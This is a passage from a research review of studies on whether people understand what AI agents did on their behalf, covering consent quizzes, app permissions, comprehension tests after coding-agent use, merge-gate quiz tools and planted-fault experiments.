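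The researchers measured performance by how far the centre of the working robots was from the target. In the second round of tasks, people with higher probe scores tended to get the robots closer, with a correlation of −0.61 between score and distance. Level 1 scores (−0.64) and level 3 scores (−0.60) correlated more strongly with distance than level 2 scores (−0.32). SART scores did not correlate significantly with distance.

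A correlation of 0.61 is far above the average of 0.26 in the 2022 meta-analysis by Bakdash and his colleagues, but there are reasons to discount it. With 31 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Wattearachchi and colleagues also say they concentrated on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, which is a milder form of the selection that inflated Endsley's averages. On the moving-hazard task, performance got much worse between rounds, from a median distance of 2.4 metres to 9.5, but overall probe scores did not change significantly.

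The paper reports a correlation of −0.51 between SAGAT probe scores and SART self-ratings, and describes this as agreement, with people who knew more also feeling more aware. But high scores mean high awareness on both measures, so a negative correlation would mean that people who knew more rated themselves lower. Either the minus sign or the description is wrong. Which one it is matters for anyone hoping to replace probes with a questionnaire, although in either case the self-ratings did not predict how close the robots got.

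### How far the results carry over to AI agents

The machines in these experiments could do very little. The Minecraft robot had nine possible actions, and RoboLeader could only suggest a detour. The researchers could therefore easily write multiple-choice questions covering nearly everything a supervisor might need to know. But the designer's agent could have done many different things with her email, her calendar and a saved card. If a tester asks her whether it created a folder, a draft or a forwarding rule, she learns from the question that there might be a forwarding rule. She may then answer correctly even if she didn't know about the rule before being asked.

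The tasks were also fixed in advance, and the participants had trained for them. Wright and colleagues gave participants about an hour and a half of instruction and required them to score 90% on a test before the first mission. The designer had no training and asked for help with "anything urgent". Nobody could have listed in advance the facts she would need, because the forwarding rule became important only once the agent had created it.

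RoboLeader's suggestions resemble the permission requests that agents send to their users, so the short reason that prevented so many wrong approvals might help those users too. But participants could check that reason against the commander's messages, while the designer who tapped "allow" in a meeting had nothing to check a reason against. The reason might also be inaccurate. The Minecraft screen showed the tree that controlled the robot, but an agent built on a language model generates its explanation as more text, which may not match what led to the action.

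The largest difference between these supervisors and the designer is that they were all present. The designer would have failed every question about her inbox in a freeze probe at three o'clock, because she had delegated the work in order to stop thinking about it. That wouldn't be the fault of the agent's interface. Her knowledge starts to matter when she comes back, reads the summary and has to decide whether anything needs correcting. Endsley and Kiris's result suggests that she will understand less than if she had done the work herself. She might still understand more than someone who had half-watched the agent all afternoon, since she would read the summary fresh and for a purpose. These experiments can't settle that, because none of their supervisors went away and came back.

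## Comprehension quizzes from research consent and app permissions

When the designer gets back at five, she will learn most of what she knows about the agent's work from two texts, the summary it left for her and the permission request she accepted on her phone. Medical researchers have tested for decades how well people understand texts they agree to. Before someone joins a clinical trial, researchers have to explain it and get the person's informed consent, usually as a signature on a form. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists five elements of consent: the person acts voluntarily, is able to decide, receives the relevant information, understands it and makes a decision. A signature shows that the person received the form and agreed to it, but researchers have to test whether they understood it.

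One experiment shows that agreeing to an app's privacy policy reveals little about whether a person understood it. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents went through the app's privacy policy and then answered six questions about it from memory, needing five correct answers to pass. In three of the six groups, parents could consent regardless of their score. In those groups, 107 of the 110 parents who failed agreed to the policy, as did 31 of the 32 who passed.

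### Questionnaires, pass marks and teach-back

In 2001, Steven Joffe and his colleagues published the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) for people in cancer trials. *Quality of informed consent in cancer clinical trials* reports their survey of patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and its affiliated hospitals. The questionnaire measures actual and felt understanding separately. In Part A, patients mark 20 statements about their trial "agree", "unsure" or "disagree". One statement says that all the treatments in the trial are standard for the patient's type of cancer. A patient who agrees has probably missed that the trial is testing something unproven. In Part B, patients rate how well they understood 14 aspects of the trial, from 1 ("I didn't understand this at all") to 5. A patient can give a 5 for the risks and still get the statements about risk wrong.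 Researchers still use the questionnaire. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* studies a Swedish-language version in a prostate cancer trial and also includes patients who had declined to take part, with the wording adapted for them.

A short quiz with a pass mark can be part of the consent process. In the other three groups of the privacy experiment, parents who scored below 80% had to review the material and retake the quiz, and those who failed a second time could not consent. The weakness of a pass mark is that it applies to the total score, so a parent could pass despite missing the hardest question, which only 32.4% of the parents answered correctly on the first attempt.

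In teach-back, people explain the study in their own words, and the researcher corrects any mistakes and asks them to explain it again. Teach-back avoids a problem with multiple-choice questions, which show people the right answer. According to an article in Applied Clinical Trials, such questions test recognition rather than recall, and someone who guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

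Question format seems to affect results. Tam and colleagues found that when researchers asked open questions, as teach-back does, fewer participants could state the study's purpose or name one of its risks. Fewer also understood that taking part was voluntary and that they could leave. The studies being compared differed in other ways too, but this is the result one would expect if closed questions overstate understanding. A drawback of open questions is that somebody has to grade the answers.

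### What trial participants understand

Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants, mostly patients and parents of patients. They left out studies of ways to improve consent, so the figures reflect ordinary practice.

| What the participant should know | Share who knew it |
|---|---|
| They can leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% |
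| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% |
| How they might benefit | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| How the study protects confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment is available if they leave | 64.1% |
| The trial compares treatments | 62.9% |
| The treatment may not work | 62.4% |
| At least one specific risk, by name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% |
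| Chance decides who gets which treatment | 52.1% |

Results varied widely between studies, and some averages are imprecise. The average share of people who understood the role of chance, for example, is plausibly anywhere from 41% to 63%. Still, people did best on simple facts about their own position, such as being free to leave, and worst on how the trial works. They were also more likely to know that there were risks than to be able to name one. This gap resembles the one between Endsley's first two levels of awareness.

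Understanding did not improve over 30 years on any of these topics. Trials may have become harder to explain as fast as the explanations improved, or researchers may not have tried hard enough. Tam and colleagues also say their analysis may have been too weak to detect a change. *The reality of informed consent*, a later systematic review, found generally lower comprehension than Tam and colleagues did, with much the same weak points: placebos, random assignment, risks and side effects.

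### What raises the scores

In a 2004 review in *JAMA*, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel concluded that videos, computer presentations and improved consent forms had limited success in improving research participants' understanding. More time spent talking one-to-one with a member of the study team or a neutral educator seemed to work best.

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all tested in randomised trials. In the pooled results, improved forms appeared to raise scores by an average of 1.73 standard deviations, which would put a typical reader of an improved form ahead of about 96% of the people who read the ordinary one. An effect that large is hard to believe, and it is partly explained by simulated studies, where nobody was really joining a trial. The effect was 2.23 in those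 studies but only 0.57 in real ones, where it could have been due to chance. Of the 22 improved forms, 9 raised scores significantly. In one trial, researchers rewrote a college-level form so that a twelve-year-old could read it, and the average score rose from 56% to 58%.

Longer discussions raised scores significantly in three of six trials. In the best example, patients who got a telephone call from a cancer nurse averaged 83%, compared with 66% for those who didn't. A group discussion that replaced individual counselling made no difference. The size of the average benefit is unclear, because the paper gives it as 0.53 in the abstract and 1.03 in the results. Extra conversation also takes extra time, so a comparison with a form alone can't show whether the conversation or the time helped.

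Many people don't read what they are shown. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, parents who got the privacy policy as plain text had to scroll to the end, but half spent ten seconds or less on it. In this group, 17.4% passed the quiz, compared with 41.7% of parents who also saw seven illustrated slides, each shown for at least five seconds. The difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

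### Whether repeating a quiz teaches more than the answers

Correcting people's mistakes on a quiz and asking again can raise their scores, but the evidence that it helps them remember the information later is limited and mixed. In a 1983 trial with 100 elderly volunteers, included in a review by Nishimura and colleagues, people who made any mistakes repeated the quiz up to three times. They averaged 89%, against 69% for people who took it once, but they did not remember significantly more later. In another trial, quizzes with feedback did improve memory.

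In the privacy experiment, the 113 parents who had to repeat the quiz learned which questions they had got wrong, but not the right answers. After looking at the material again, 75 improved their score and 29 passed. They corrected about half of their wrong answers, but also changed at least a fifth of their right answers to wrong ones, which suggests that many of the original answers had been guesses.

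Some of the improvement would probably have happened without any learning. The parents who repeated the quiz had scored badly the first time, some of them through bad luck, and such a group tends to do better on a second try. Hearing that an answer was wrong also ruled out one option on the second quiz, which had the same six questions. Ma and colleagues did not have a comparison group that repeated the quiz without reviewing the policy. They caution that a pass shows only how well a person did on those questions at that moment.

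A better check on understanding would be a new question that depends on the same fact, preferably asked later. If the designer learns that her forwarding rule is permanent, she can repeat that word a minute later without understanding it. Asking her where an invoice will go in spring, after she has changed accountants, would show whether she understands the rule.

### Android permissions in 2011

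Software makers face the same problem as consent researchers when they ask for access to a person's data. In 2011, just before installing an app, Android users saw a list of everything it would be able to do, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. Google has since moved the most sensitive requests to the time when an app needs the access. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), the best-known study of whether people understand such requests, used an online survey of 308 users and interviews with 25 others to test how well the original list worked.

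Each survey respondent saw three permission warnings, drawn at random from eleven, and ticked what each one allowed an app to do. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. By this strict standard, 21% of the answers were correct, and eight people, fewer than 3%, got all three right. However, 53% of answers included at least one right option. Many people knew roughly what a permission was about but not exactly what it allowed. The heading above a warning often misled them. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls.

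The researchers got one answer wrong themselves. They had assumed that the camera permission did not cover the photo library, and later discovered that any app could view or edit the library without permission. The correct answers to a quiz about software therefore have to come from what the system does, not from what its labels imply.

In the interviews, the researchers asked people to install a coupon app on their own phones and watched whether they looked at the permissions. Only 4 of 24 did, and 10 did not know the permissions list existed. People then explained in their own words the permissions of an app they already used. On average, 39% of their explanations were correct, so familiarity with the app did not help much.

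Finally, the researchers asked whether that app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One woman had asked what the relevant permission meant and had correctly repeated the explanation in her own words, but a few minutes later she still said that her app could not send messages. Her answer is a problem for teach-back, because she could restate the explanation but not apply it.

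Most of the mistakes were overestimates of what the app could do. Of the 21 people whose app could not send text messages, 11 thought that it could. They inferred this from listed permissions, such as internet access, because they did not know that text messages had a separate permission. Felt and colleagues concluded that people can't work out what an app is unable to do unless they know which permissions are missing.

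### The access people give to AI agents

Recent research on agents has more often asked people what access they want to give than tested whether they know what they have given. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked participants to choose which tools and data an imaginary assistant should use for tasks such as planning a trip. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, 203 people in the United States answered each request on a scale from "always share" to "never share". The same person often allowed a type of data, such as location, for one app and refused it for another. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a study with a simulated assistant in which about 95% of participants allowed automatic sharing at least once. None of these results show whether participants could have said afterwards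 what the assistant was allowed to share.

Of the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, and 58.9% said that they would never let an agent into their email or other personal information. The paper also cites a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its requests. The two findings are compatible because most requests may well be harmless, but neither measures understanding. The Android survey is a reason to be wary of self-reports, since 56.7% of its respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 5 of the 25 people interviewed could describe a case in detail.

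There is some evidence that people understand requests better than the Android results suggest. *OAuthHub* (2026) reports an online survey about OAuth, the standard that lets one online service use a person's data in another. Many connectors between agents and email or calendars also rely on it. Between 91% and 97% of participants understood that an ordinary request from Zoom, Uber or Notability would give the app full access to the personal data in question. They may have done well because full access is easier to understand than the limits of access, which the Android questions tested. Whether the designer's agent could place another order without asking her is also a question about limits.

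Interviews suggest that people are much less sure about agents. *PrivWeb* (2025) reports that many interviewees had no clear idea what data web agents, which operate a browser for the user, collected or shared. One thought that an agent could "crawl all information" in the browser. That belief may be accurate, or it may be too broad, like the Android users' belief that their apps could send messages. It depends on the agent and its settings, so interviewers can't tell without checking the settings.

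Users may also lack the information they need to answer a quiz correctly. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) examined the descriptions of 878 cybersecurity skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load to do a particular job. Of these descriptions, 92.1% listed what the skill needed to work, such as tools or input files, but only 51.4% mentioned its limits and 19.0% included an example. Only 20 included all three and also named the output. A program identified these features by searching for typical phrases, so the percentages are rough, and the study did not test any readers. But if a description omits a skill's limits, a wrong answer about those limits does not show that the user overlooked something in it.

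### A fixed plan and a growing record

Much of this applies to a test for the designer. She should rate her own understanding and answer factual questions separately, as patients do on the QuIC. In the privacy experiment, 85.4% of parents felt that they understood the policy, although only 99 of the 293 had passed the quiz, even counting second attempts. Parents who took the quiz only once had seen the right answers by then, so some of their confidence may have been justified. Any pass mark should apply to each essential fact rather than the total, so that nine easy answers about folders can't make up for missing the forwarding rule. The task determines which facts are essential and how high to set the mark. The questions should also be open-ended, so that they don't reveal what the agent did.

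The main difference is timing. Researchers disclose a trial's plan beforehand, and it is largely the same for every participant, so they can write 20 statements once and try them out on a few patients before using them on hundreds. The designer's agent had no such plan, so somebody would have to write new questions for every afternoon's work. The designer could have answered every question about the agent's permissions correctly at one o'clock and still not have known at five that it had created a rule.

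Permissions also stay in force after people stop paying attention to them. Tam and colleagues found that the later researchers tested participants, the fewer could name a risk or understand how the study would handle their information. An agent may use access months after its user granted it.

The remedies for a failed quiz also differ. If a patient fails before the trial starts, a nurse can explain the trial again and nothing has been lost. If the designer fails at five o'clock, an explanation will help her delete the rule, but it won't bring back the messages already sent to her accountant.

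## Quizzes given to people after a coding agent has worked for them

Researchers who quiz programmers about a coding agent's work need new questions each time. A coding agent will write different code for two people who ask for the same website, so a question about one person's code may make no sense to the other. Some researchers now have a language model write the questions from each person's code. Programming is a good place to try this because researchers can check every answer against the code the agent wrote.

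### A game built with an agent or a chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game called zic-zac-zoe. The game is a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. The students had 50 minutes and worked in an HTML file for the page's structure, a CSS file for its appearance and a JavaScript file for the game's logic.

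The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two AI tools. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly, showed each edit for the student to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and gave only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so its users had to write the code themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Current agents are much more capable, and their users may work with the code even less.

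Nobody told the students that questions would follow. After finishing, they answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. They then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this extension.

### How a language model wrote the questions

Six of the questions tested recall. In three of them, students picked out the page elements, style selectors and functions that appeared in their code. In the other three, they saw two snippets that did the same thing and chose their own. The right answers came from the student's files, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, wrote only the wrong options.

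The other six questions tested reasoning about three parts of the code: the line that shows whose turn it is, the rule that centres the page and the function that draws the board. For each part, students answered one question about its purpose and one about what would happen if it changed. For example, a student might have to describe the board if the drawing loop left out the last row. The researchers wrote templates for these questions, and GPT-5.2 filled in the names and lines from each student's code. A professional web developer reviewed the templates.

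Balepur and colleagues also checked the finished questions. Depending on the kind of recall question, 94% to 100% had right options that were in the student's code and wrong options that weren't. They also read 40 of the reasoning questions, and all had correct answers, although one was about a different function from the one intended.

A multiple-choice question can also reveal its own answer, for instance if the model writes the wrong options in a noticeably different style. Two students who had not seen the code answered 12 recall questions to test for this. They got 38% right, where guessing would give 50%. This rules out obvious clues, but two people's answers are too few to rule out slight ones. The test would be even more useful for the reasoning questions, because a student who knows CSS might work out what a snippet does without having seen it.

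### What the students knew about their own code

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Say which of two snippets is yours | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a snippet is for | 63% | 86% |
| Say what would happen if a snippet changed | 74% | 75% |

Agent users finished the game faster and met more of its requirements than chatbot users, but they knew less about their code. They scored about 67% on average across the four types of question, compared with 84% for chatbot users. The overall difference was significant (p < .002). The averages were more than 0.8 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), so a typical chatbot user scored higher than nearly four in five agent users.

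The largest gap was in how well students recognised their own code, where agent users did little better than guessing. This gap probably matters least, because the two snippets did the same thing and a student who picked the wrong one could still be right about how the game worked. Agent users were also often wrong about what a piece of their code was for, which is more worrying.

The questions about changes were the exception, with almost no difference between the groups (p = .92). Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The first explanation is unconvincing, because both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Students may also have worked out the answers from the snippets on the screen and what they already knew about websites. With only three such questions per student, the experiment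 could have missed a difference of about 15 points. Still, these questions are the closest to what someone like the designer needs to know, since she has to know what will happen to tomorrow's invoice rather than remember how a forwarding rule is worded.

A quiz can be too easy to reveal differences in understanding. White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 students short pieces of someone else's code to read, with or without an AI to explain them (*Feeling Easier, Working Harder*). Scores on the quiz afterwards were close to the maximum either way, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the explanations would have helped with harder code.

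### Prior skill and careless approval

Before the task, the students took a separate 12-question quiz on web programming. Among chatbot users, those with higher quiz scores built better games. Among agent users, beginners' games were as good as experts', but the experts still understood their code better.

Prior skill raised comprehension scores in both groups, so the scores partly reflect what students knew before they started. The groups can still be compared because the researchers assigned the tools at random, but one person's score doesn't measure only how closely that person followed the agent's work.

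Agent users could skip reviewing an edit by sending another prompt, which accepted the edit automatically. The six students who did this averaged 62% on the comprehension questions, while the seven who approved changes file by file averaged 78%. The careful reviewers also had more prior skill, but careful review was still associated with higher scores after the researchers controlled for that. With so few students, this evidence is only suggestive, and students may have reviewed the code more carefully because they understood it. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot users' average, so reviewing code may not fully make up for not having written it.

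Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, and they also scored lower on the quiz. Across both groups, students who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. This agreement is stronger than researchers have usually found between pilots' self-ratings and their answers to freeze probes, though part of it reflects the difference between the two groups. Most agent users still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

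Despite their lower comprehension, agent users did about as well as the other group on the extension. According to Balepur and colleagues, two effects cancelled out. Agent users started with better code, which was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on the extension, but they understood it less, which was associated with a loss of about 20 points. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the researchers randomised which tool students used, not how well they understood their code. More motivated students, for example, might have done better on both the quiz and the extension.

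### Between an author and a stranger

A useful baseline for an agent's user is someone who has never seen the code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) included this baseline in a study of 35 students, academics and developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java alone, wrote another with help from a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then made small alterations to all three pieces of code and asked participants to find them.

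Participants found 89% of the alterations in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the model and 67% in the unfamiliar code. After adjusting for differences such as experience, the researchers estimated that each alteration took about 33 seconds to find in participants' own code, 42 seconds in code produced with the model and 87 seconds in unfamiliar code. So people knew code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written, but much better than code from someone else. To produce code with the model, participants had to prompt it, copy its answers into their files and get the code to pass a set of tests. Someone who leaves all of this to an agent may know the code less well than these participants did.

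Only 15 of the 33 participants who rated their understanding gave different ratings for the two pieces of code they had produced. The other 18 rated both the same, so many participants had not noticed a difference in their understanding, though for some there may not have been one.

People can also fail to understand code they wrote by hand. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, questioned students on a beginners' programming course about small programs they had just submitted. A third of them struggled to explain their own code, before coding agents existed. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, like the chatbot users in the game experiment, to tell whether using an agent caused a person's low score.

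### Explaining the work in one's own words

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, used open questions instead of multiple choice and asked developers to explain their work aloud. Their method, called Say, Do, Understand, separately records what developers write to an agent, what they do on screen and what they can explain afterwards.

In the trial, ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to add features to an unfamiliar golf application of about 67,000 lines. They had up to two and a quarter hours for six tasks, and 136 automated tests measured how much of the result worked.

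After each task, an interviewer asked the developer to explain the process and then the solution. The process answer earned 0 to 3 points, with 1 for only listing actions and 3 for a connected account of what the developer tried, why, and how it ended. The solution answer earned 0 to 4 points, with 1 for an answer that got a central mechanism wrong, such as where the data goes, and 4 for a correct, specific account of much of the change. Three language models graded each answer against the code the developer had submitted, so a general account of how such a feature ought to work was not enough. The final grade was the one that at least two of the models agreed on.

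For the designer, the process would be how the forwarding rule came about, and the solution would be what the rule now does.

The researchers added up each developer's understanding scores for the first two tasks, for a maximum of 14. Eight of the ten developers ranked in the same half of the group for understanding as for tests passed. The two exceptions were P06, who passed 112 tests but scored 0 for understanding, and P08, who passed 31 tests but scored 10. P06 told the interviewer, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." P08 had got only partway through the second task but could explain the unfinished work well.

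P06 is a clear example of a developer who produced working software with an agent and could not explain it. P08 is a weaker example of the opposite, since a score of 10 is barely above the median of 9.5, and the four developers in the lower half on both measures still averaged 8.5. P06's zero may understate what P06 knew, because it reflects only what P06 said in the interview. This developer spent about a sixth of the session writing prompts and must have remembered asking for something. Adding the process and solution scores together also hides the distinction the two rubrics were meant to capture.

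The five developers who scored higher on understanding spent about 27% of the session watching the agent work, compared with 11% for the other five. They also asked the agent to check its own work less often. Most of the developers read very little code, so the better explanations probably came from following the agent's steps and trying out the application. Ten people are too few to establish this, but if it is true, users who leave while the agent works may understand less of what it did.

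An earlier experiment also found that people's results can improve without a matching gain in understanding. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had 15 graduate students add one feature to an unfamiliar application without Copilot and then another with it. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but their scores on a comprehension quiz did not improve significantly. They had spent half an hour with the application before they got Copilot, so one might have expected their scores to rise even without it.

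### Learning a skill and knowing one's own work

A better-known experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), instead tested how well 52 developers had learned Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took the same 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

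In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), developers who had used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who had not averaged 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The difference was statistically significant (p = .01, d = 0.74) and was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more about errors because they made more of them and had to fix them.

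Someone who already knew Trio could have passed this quiz without doing either task, because knowing Trio is general knowledge, like knowing how mail filters work. But the recall questions in the zic-zac-zoe experiment were about code that only one student had. Shen and Tamkin's result is therefore evidence that people may become worse at checking an agent's work over time, not that they don't know what it did today.

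The evidence on learning is also more mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI while studying did better on a later test, and some of the gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares trials with results in both directions and notes that people tended to learn more when they used AI for explanations than when they had it produce the answer. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern. The four developers who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant.

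Shen and Tamkin's participants knew that a quiz was coming, unlike the students who built the game. Those with the assistant still did worse, so announcing a quiz is not enough to make people learn as much with AI as without it. But the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to delegate.

### Quizzes that block a merge

Some programmers have built quizzes into everyday work. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, and colleagues can review it before someone merges it into the main code. *PR Quiz*, an add-on by the developer dkamm, has a language model write a multiple-choice quiz when a reviewer approves a change. The reviewer has to pass before anyone can merge it. By default, the reviewer gets ten minutes and three attempts, and changes of fewer than 100 lines don't trigger a quiz.

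*I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, by IslandBytes, describes a similar tool, Commit Comprehension Gate, that tests the author of the change instead of the reviewer. Anthropic's model Claude writes three questions about the changed lines, and the author must answer all of them correctly. The author can try any number of times, but if they change the code again, Claude writes new questions.

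Both tools are easy to get past. If each question in Commit Comprehension Gate has four options, there are only 64 possible sets of answers, and an author can keep trying until one works. The tool also hides the answers in the comment that contains the questions, in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. The 100-line threshold in PR Quiz is a problem even for honest users, because the length of a change is a poor guide to its consequences. The designer's forwarding rule was one action out of forty, and a threshold like this would probably have let it through without a question.

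skills.sh's *Quiz Gate* is a set of instructions that makes the coding agent itself quiz its user before a merge. The instructions tell the agent not to go easy on the user when it grades the answers. They can't solve a more basic problem, which is that the same agent writes the code and chooses the questions. If it has missed a flaw in its own work, its questions will probably miss it too.

### Whether these quizzes can work

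People can cheat on these quizzes by having another AI answer the questions, and some do. Researchers had already put such questions to ChatGPT in *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024). In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, 25% of participants used it for the quiz as well as the coding, despite a stricter warning. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could check recordings of participants' screens.

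IslandBytes points out that Commit Comprehension Gate accepts answers only from the author's account, so colleagues and bots can't answer. But the author can still paste the questions into a chatbot. A live conversation makes that harder. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask the author of a change to explain the reasoning and assumptions behind it. This takes up a colleague's time, which the automatic quizzes were meant to save.

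An AI examiner could save some of that time. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes one that questions students about programs they have submitted. It gives separate ratings for how well they understand the code and how likely they are to have written it. One student could not explain a command that ends a loop, wrongly said the loop would keep running, and then asked for a different question because they had not written that line. Only the rating of understanding matters for an agent's user, since the agent wrote the code.

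Cheating is mainly a problem when an employer or teacher imposes the quiz. If the designer chose to take a quiz to check whether she had missed anything, she would gain nothing by having a chatbot answer it.

A more serious objection is that the model writing the questions could misread a change, mark a correct answer as wrong and block a developer who understands the code. The checks by Balepur and colleagues are encouraging, but their questions were about a small game whose requirements they had written themselves, and people wrote the templates and decided what counted as a right answer. The merge tools let a model choose the topic, write the question and decide the answer for any code.

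Taking the answers from the code itself, as Balepur and colleagues did for recall questions, can reduce such errors. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposed generating whole questions from facts about a student's program. Software can reliably work out which functions a program contains or what value a variable has at a given moment. The reason for a change is much harder to extract this way, and it may be what a reviewer most needs to know.

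Neither dkamm nor IslandBytes offers evidence that their quizzes improve understanding or prevent faults. In *Show HN*, the post that announced PR Quiz, dkamm reports only that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, wrote better questions in limited testing. A proper trial would require a quiz for a random selection of changes and none for the rest. A week later, researchers would ask the developers new questions about the same code, so that remembering the old answers wouldn't help.

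## Whether programmers notice faults planted in an agent's code

Quiz questions can give users hints about what to look for. Researchers can avoid this by planting a fault in the agent's work, not mentioning it, and seeing what the user does. Because they know what is wrong, they can usually tell from the user's behaviour, without asking, whether the user noticed the fault. For example, if the designer corrected a planted order for the wrong cartridges, she must have noticed it.

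The method is much older than AI agents. SAGE, an American air-defence system, showed its radar operators artificial aircraft during their eight-hour shifts to keep them alert and to measure how many they caught. Around 1970, Gerald Weinberg proposed hiding faults in programmers' code for similar reasons. Harlan Mills of IBM then used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remained in a program. Suppose testers find 20 of 25 planted faults and also 40 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about four fifths of the real faults, so the program began with about 50 and about ten remain.

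In studies of agents, the detection rate applies to everyday use only if the planted faults are about as easy to spot as the faults agents usually make. Researchers also need to include some correct work, because a user who rejected everything would catch every fault. Some scoring methods correct for how often users reject correct work.

### Six tasks with a coding agent

After preliminary interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults in a coding agent's work. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use the agent to write six short functions. Participants read a brief listing the requirements, then asked the agent for the code, which it put straight into the file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code also had to pass automated checks whose contents participants couldn't see.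 The researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one requirement but still passed the checks. In the last two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did the other three.

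In the billing task, the program had to total what each club member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The planted fault made it ignore refunds too, so a member who had paid $40 and got it all back would still have a total of $40. Rerunning the example from the brief might not expose the fault, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the program handled those correctly. A participant could find the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give zero, or by reading the code.

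| Task | Planted silent fault | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged classes that followed each other without overlapping | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Left members off the list for their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Kept the request listed first instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
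| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded result, or 39%. The tasks differed more than the researchers had expected, so a different six faults could easily have given a much higher or lower rate. Participants' confidence hardly varied with difficulty. They were about as sure of their work on the conflicts task, where eleven of twelve left the fault in, as on most of the others.

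### Where the checking failed

The researchers went through participants' messages, test runs and edits to see how far each attempt got. In 6 of the 71 tasks, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone. In the other 65, the participant did some further checking, but in 23 of those it was too general to help, such as asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what for.

In 40 tasks, participants tested something specific to the requirements. Five of these tests targeted the wrong risk, such as a cancelled charge in the billing task. The other 35 produced evidence that could reveal the fault, but in five of those the participant did not understand the evidence on the screen. Participants recognised the fault in the remaining 30 and fixed it in 26 of them. They fixed two more faults in other ways, at least one of them by reading the code, for a total of 28.

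Participants most often left a fault in because they never ran a relevant test. This accounts for 29 of the 43 failures, or 34 counting tests aimed at the wrong risk. In five cases, participants misread the evidence. These cases show the difference between Endsley's first two levels, perception and comprehension. A participant who sees a total of $40 after a full refund has perceived the relevant fact without understanding it.

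The four participants who recognised a fault but didn't manage to fix it count as failures in the 39% figure. The better measure of what people knew is 30 of 71 tasks, or at most 32 (42% to 45%).

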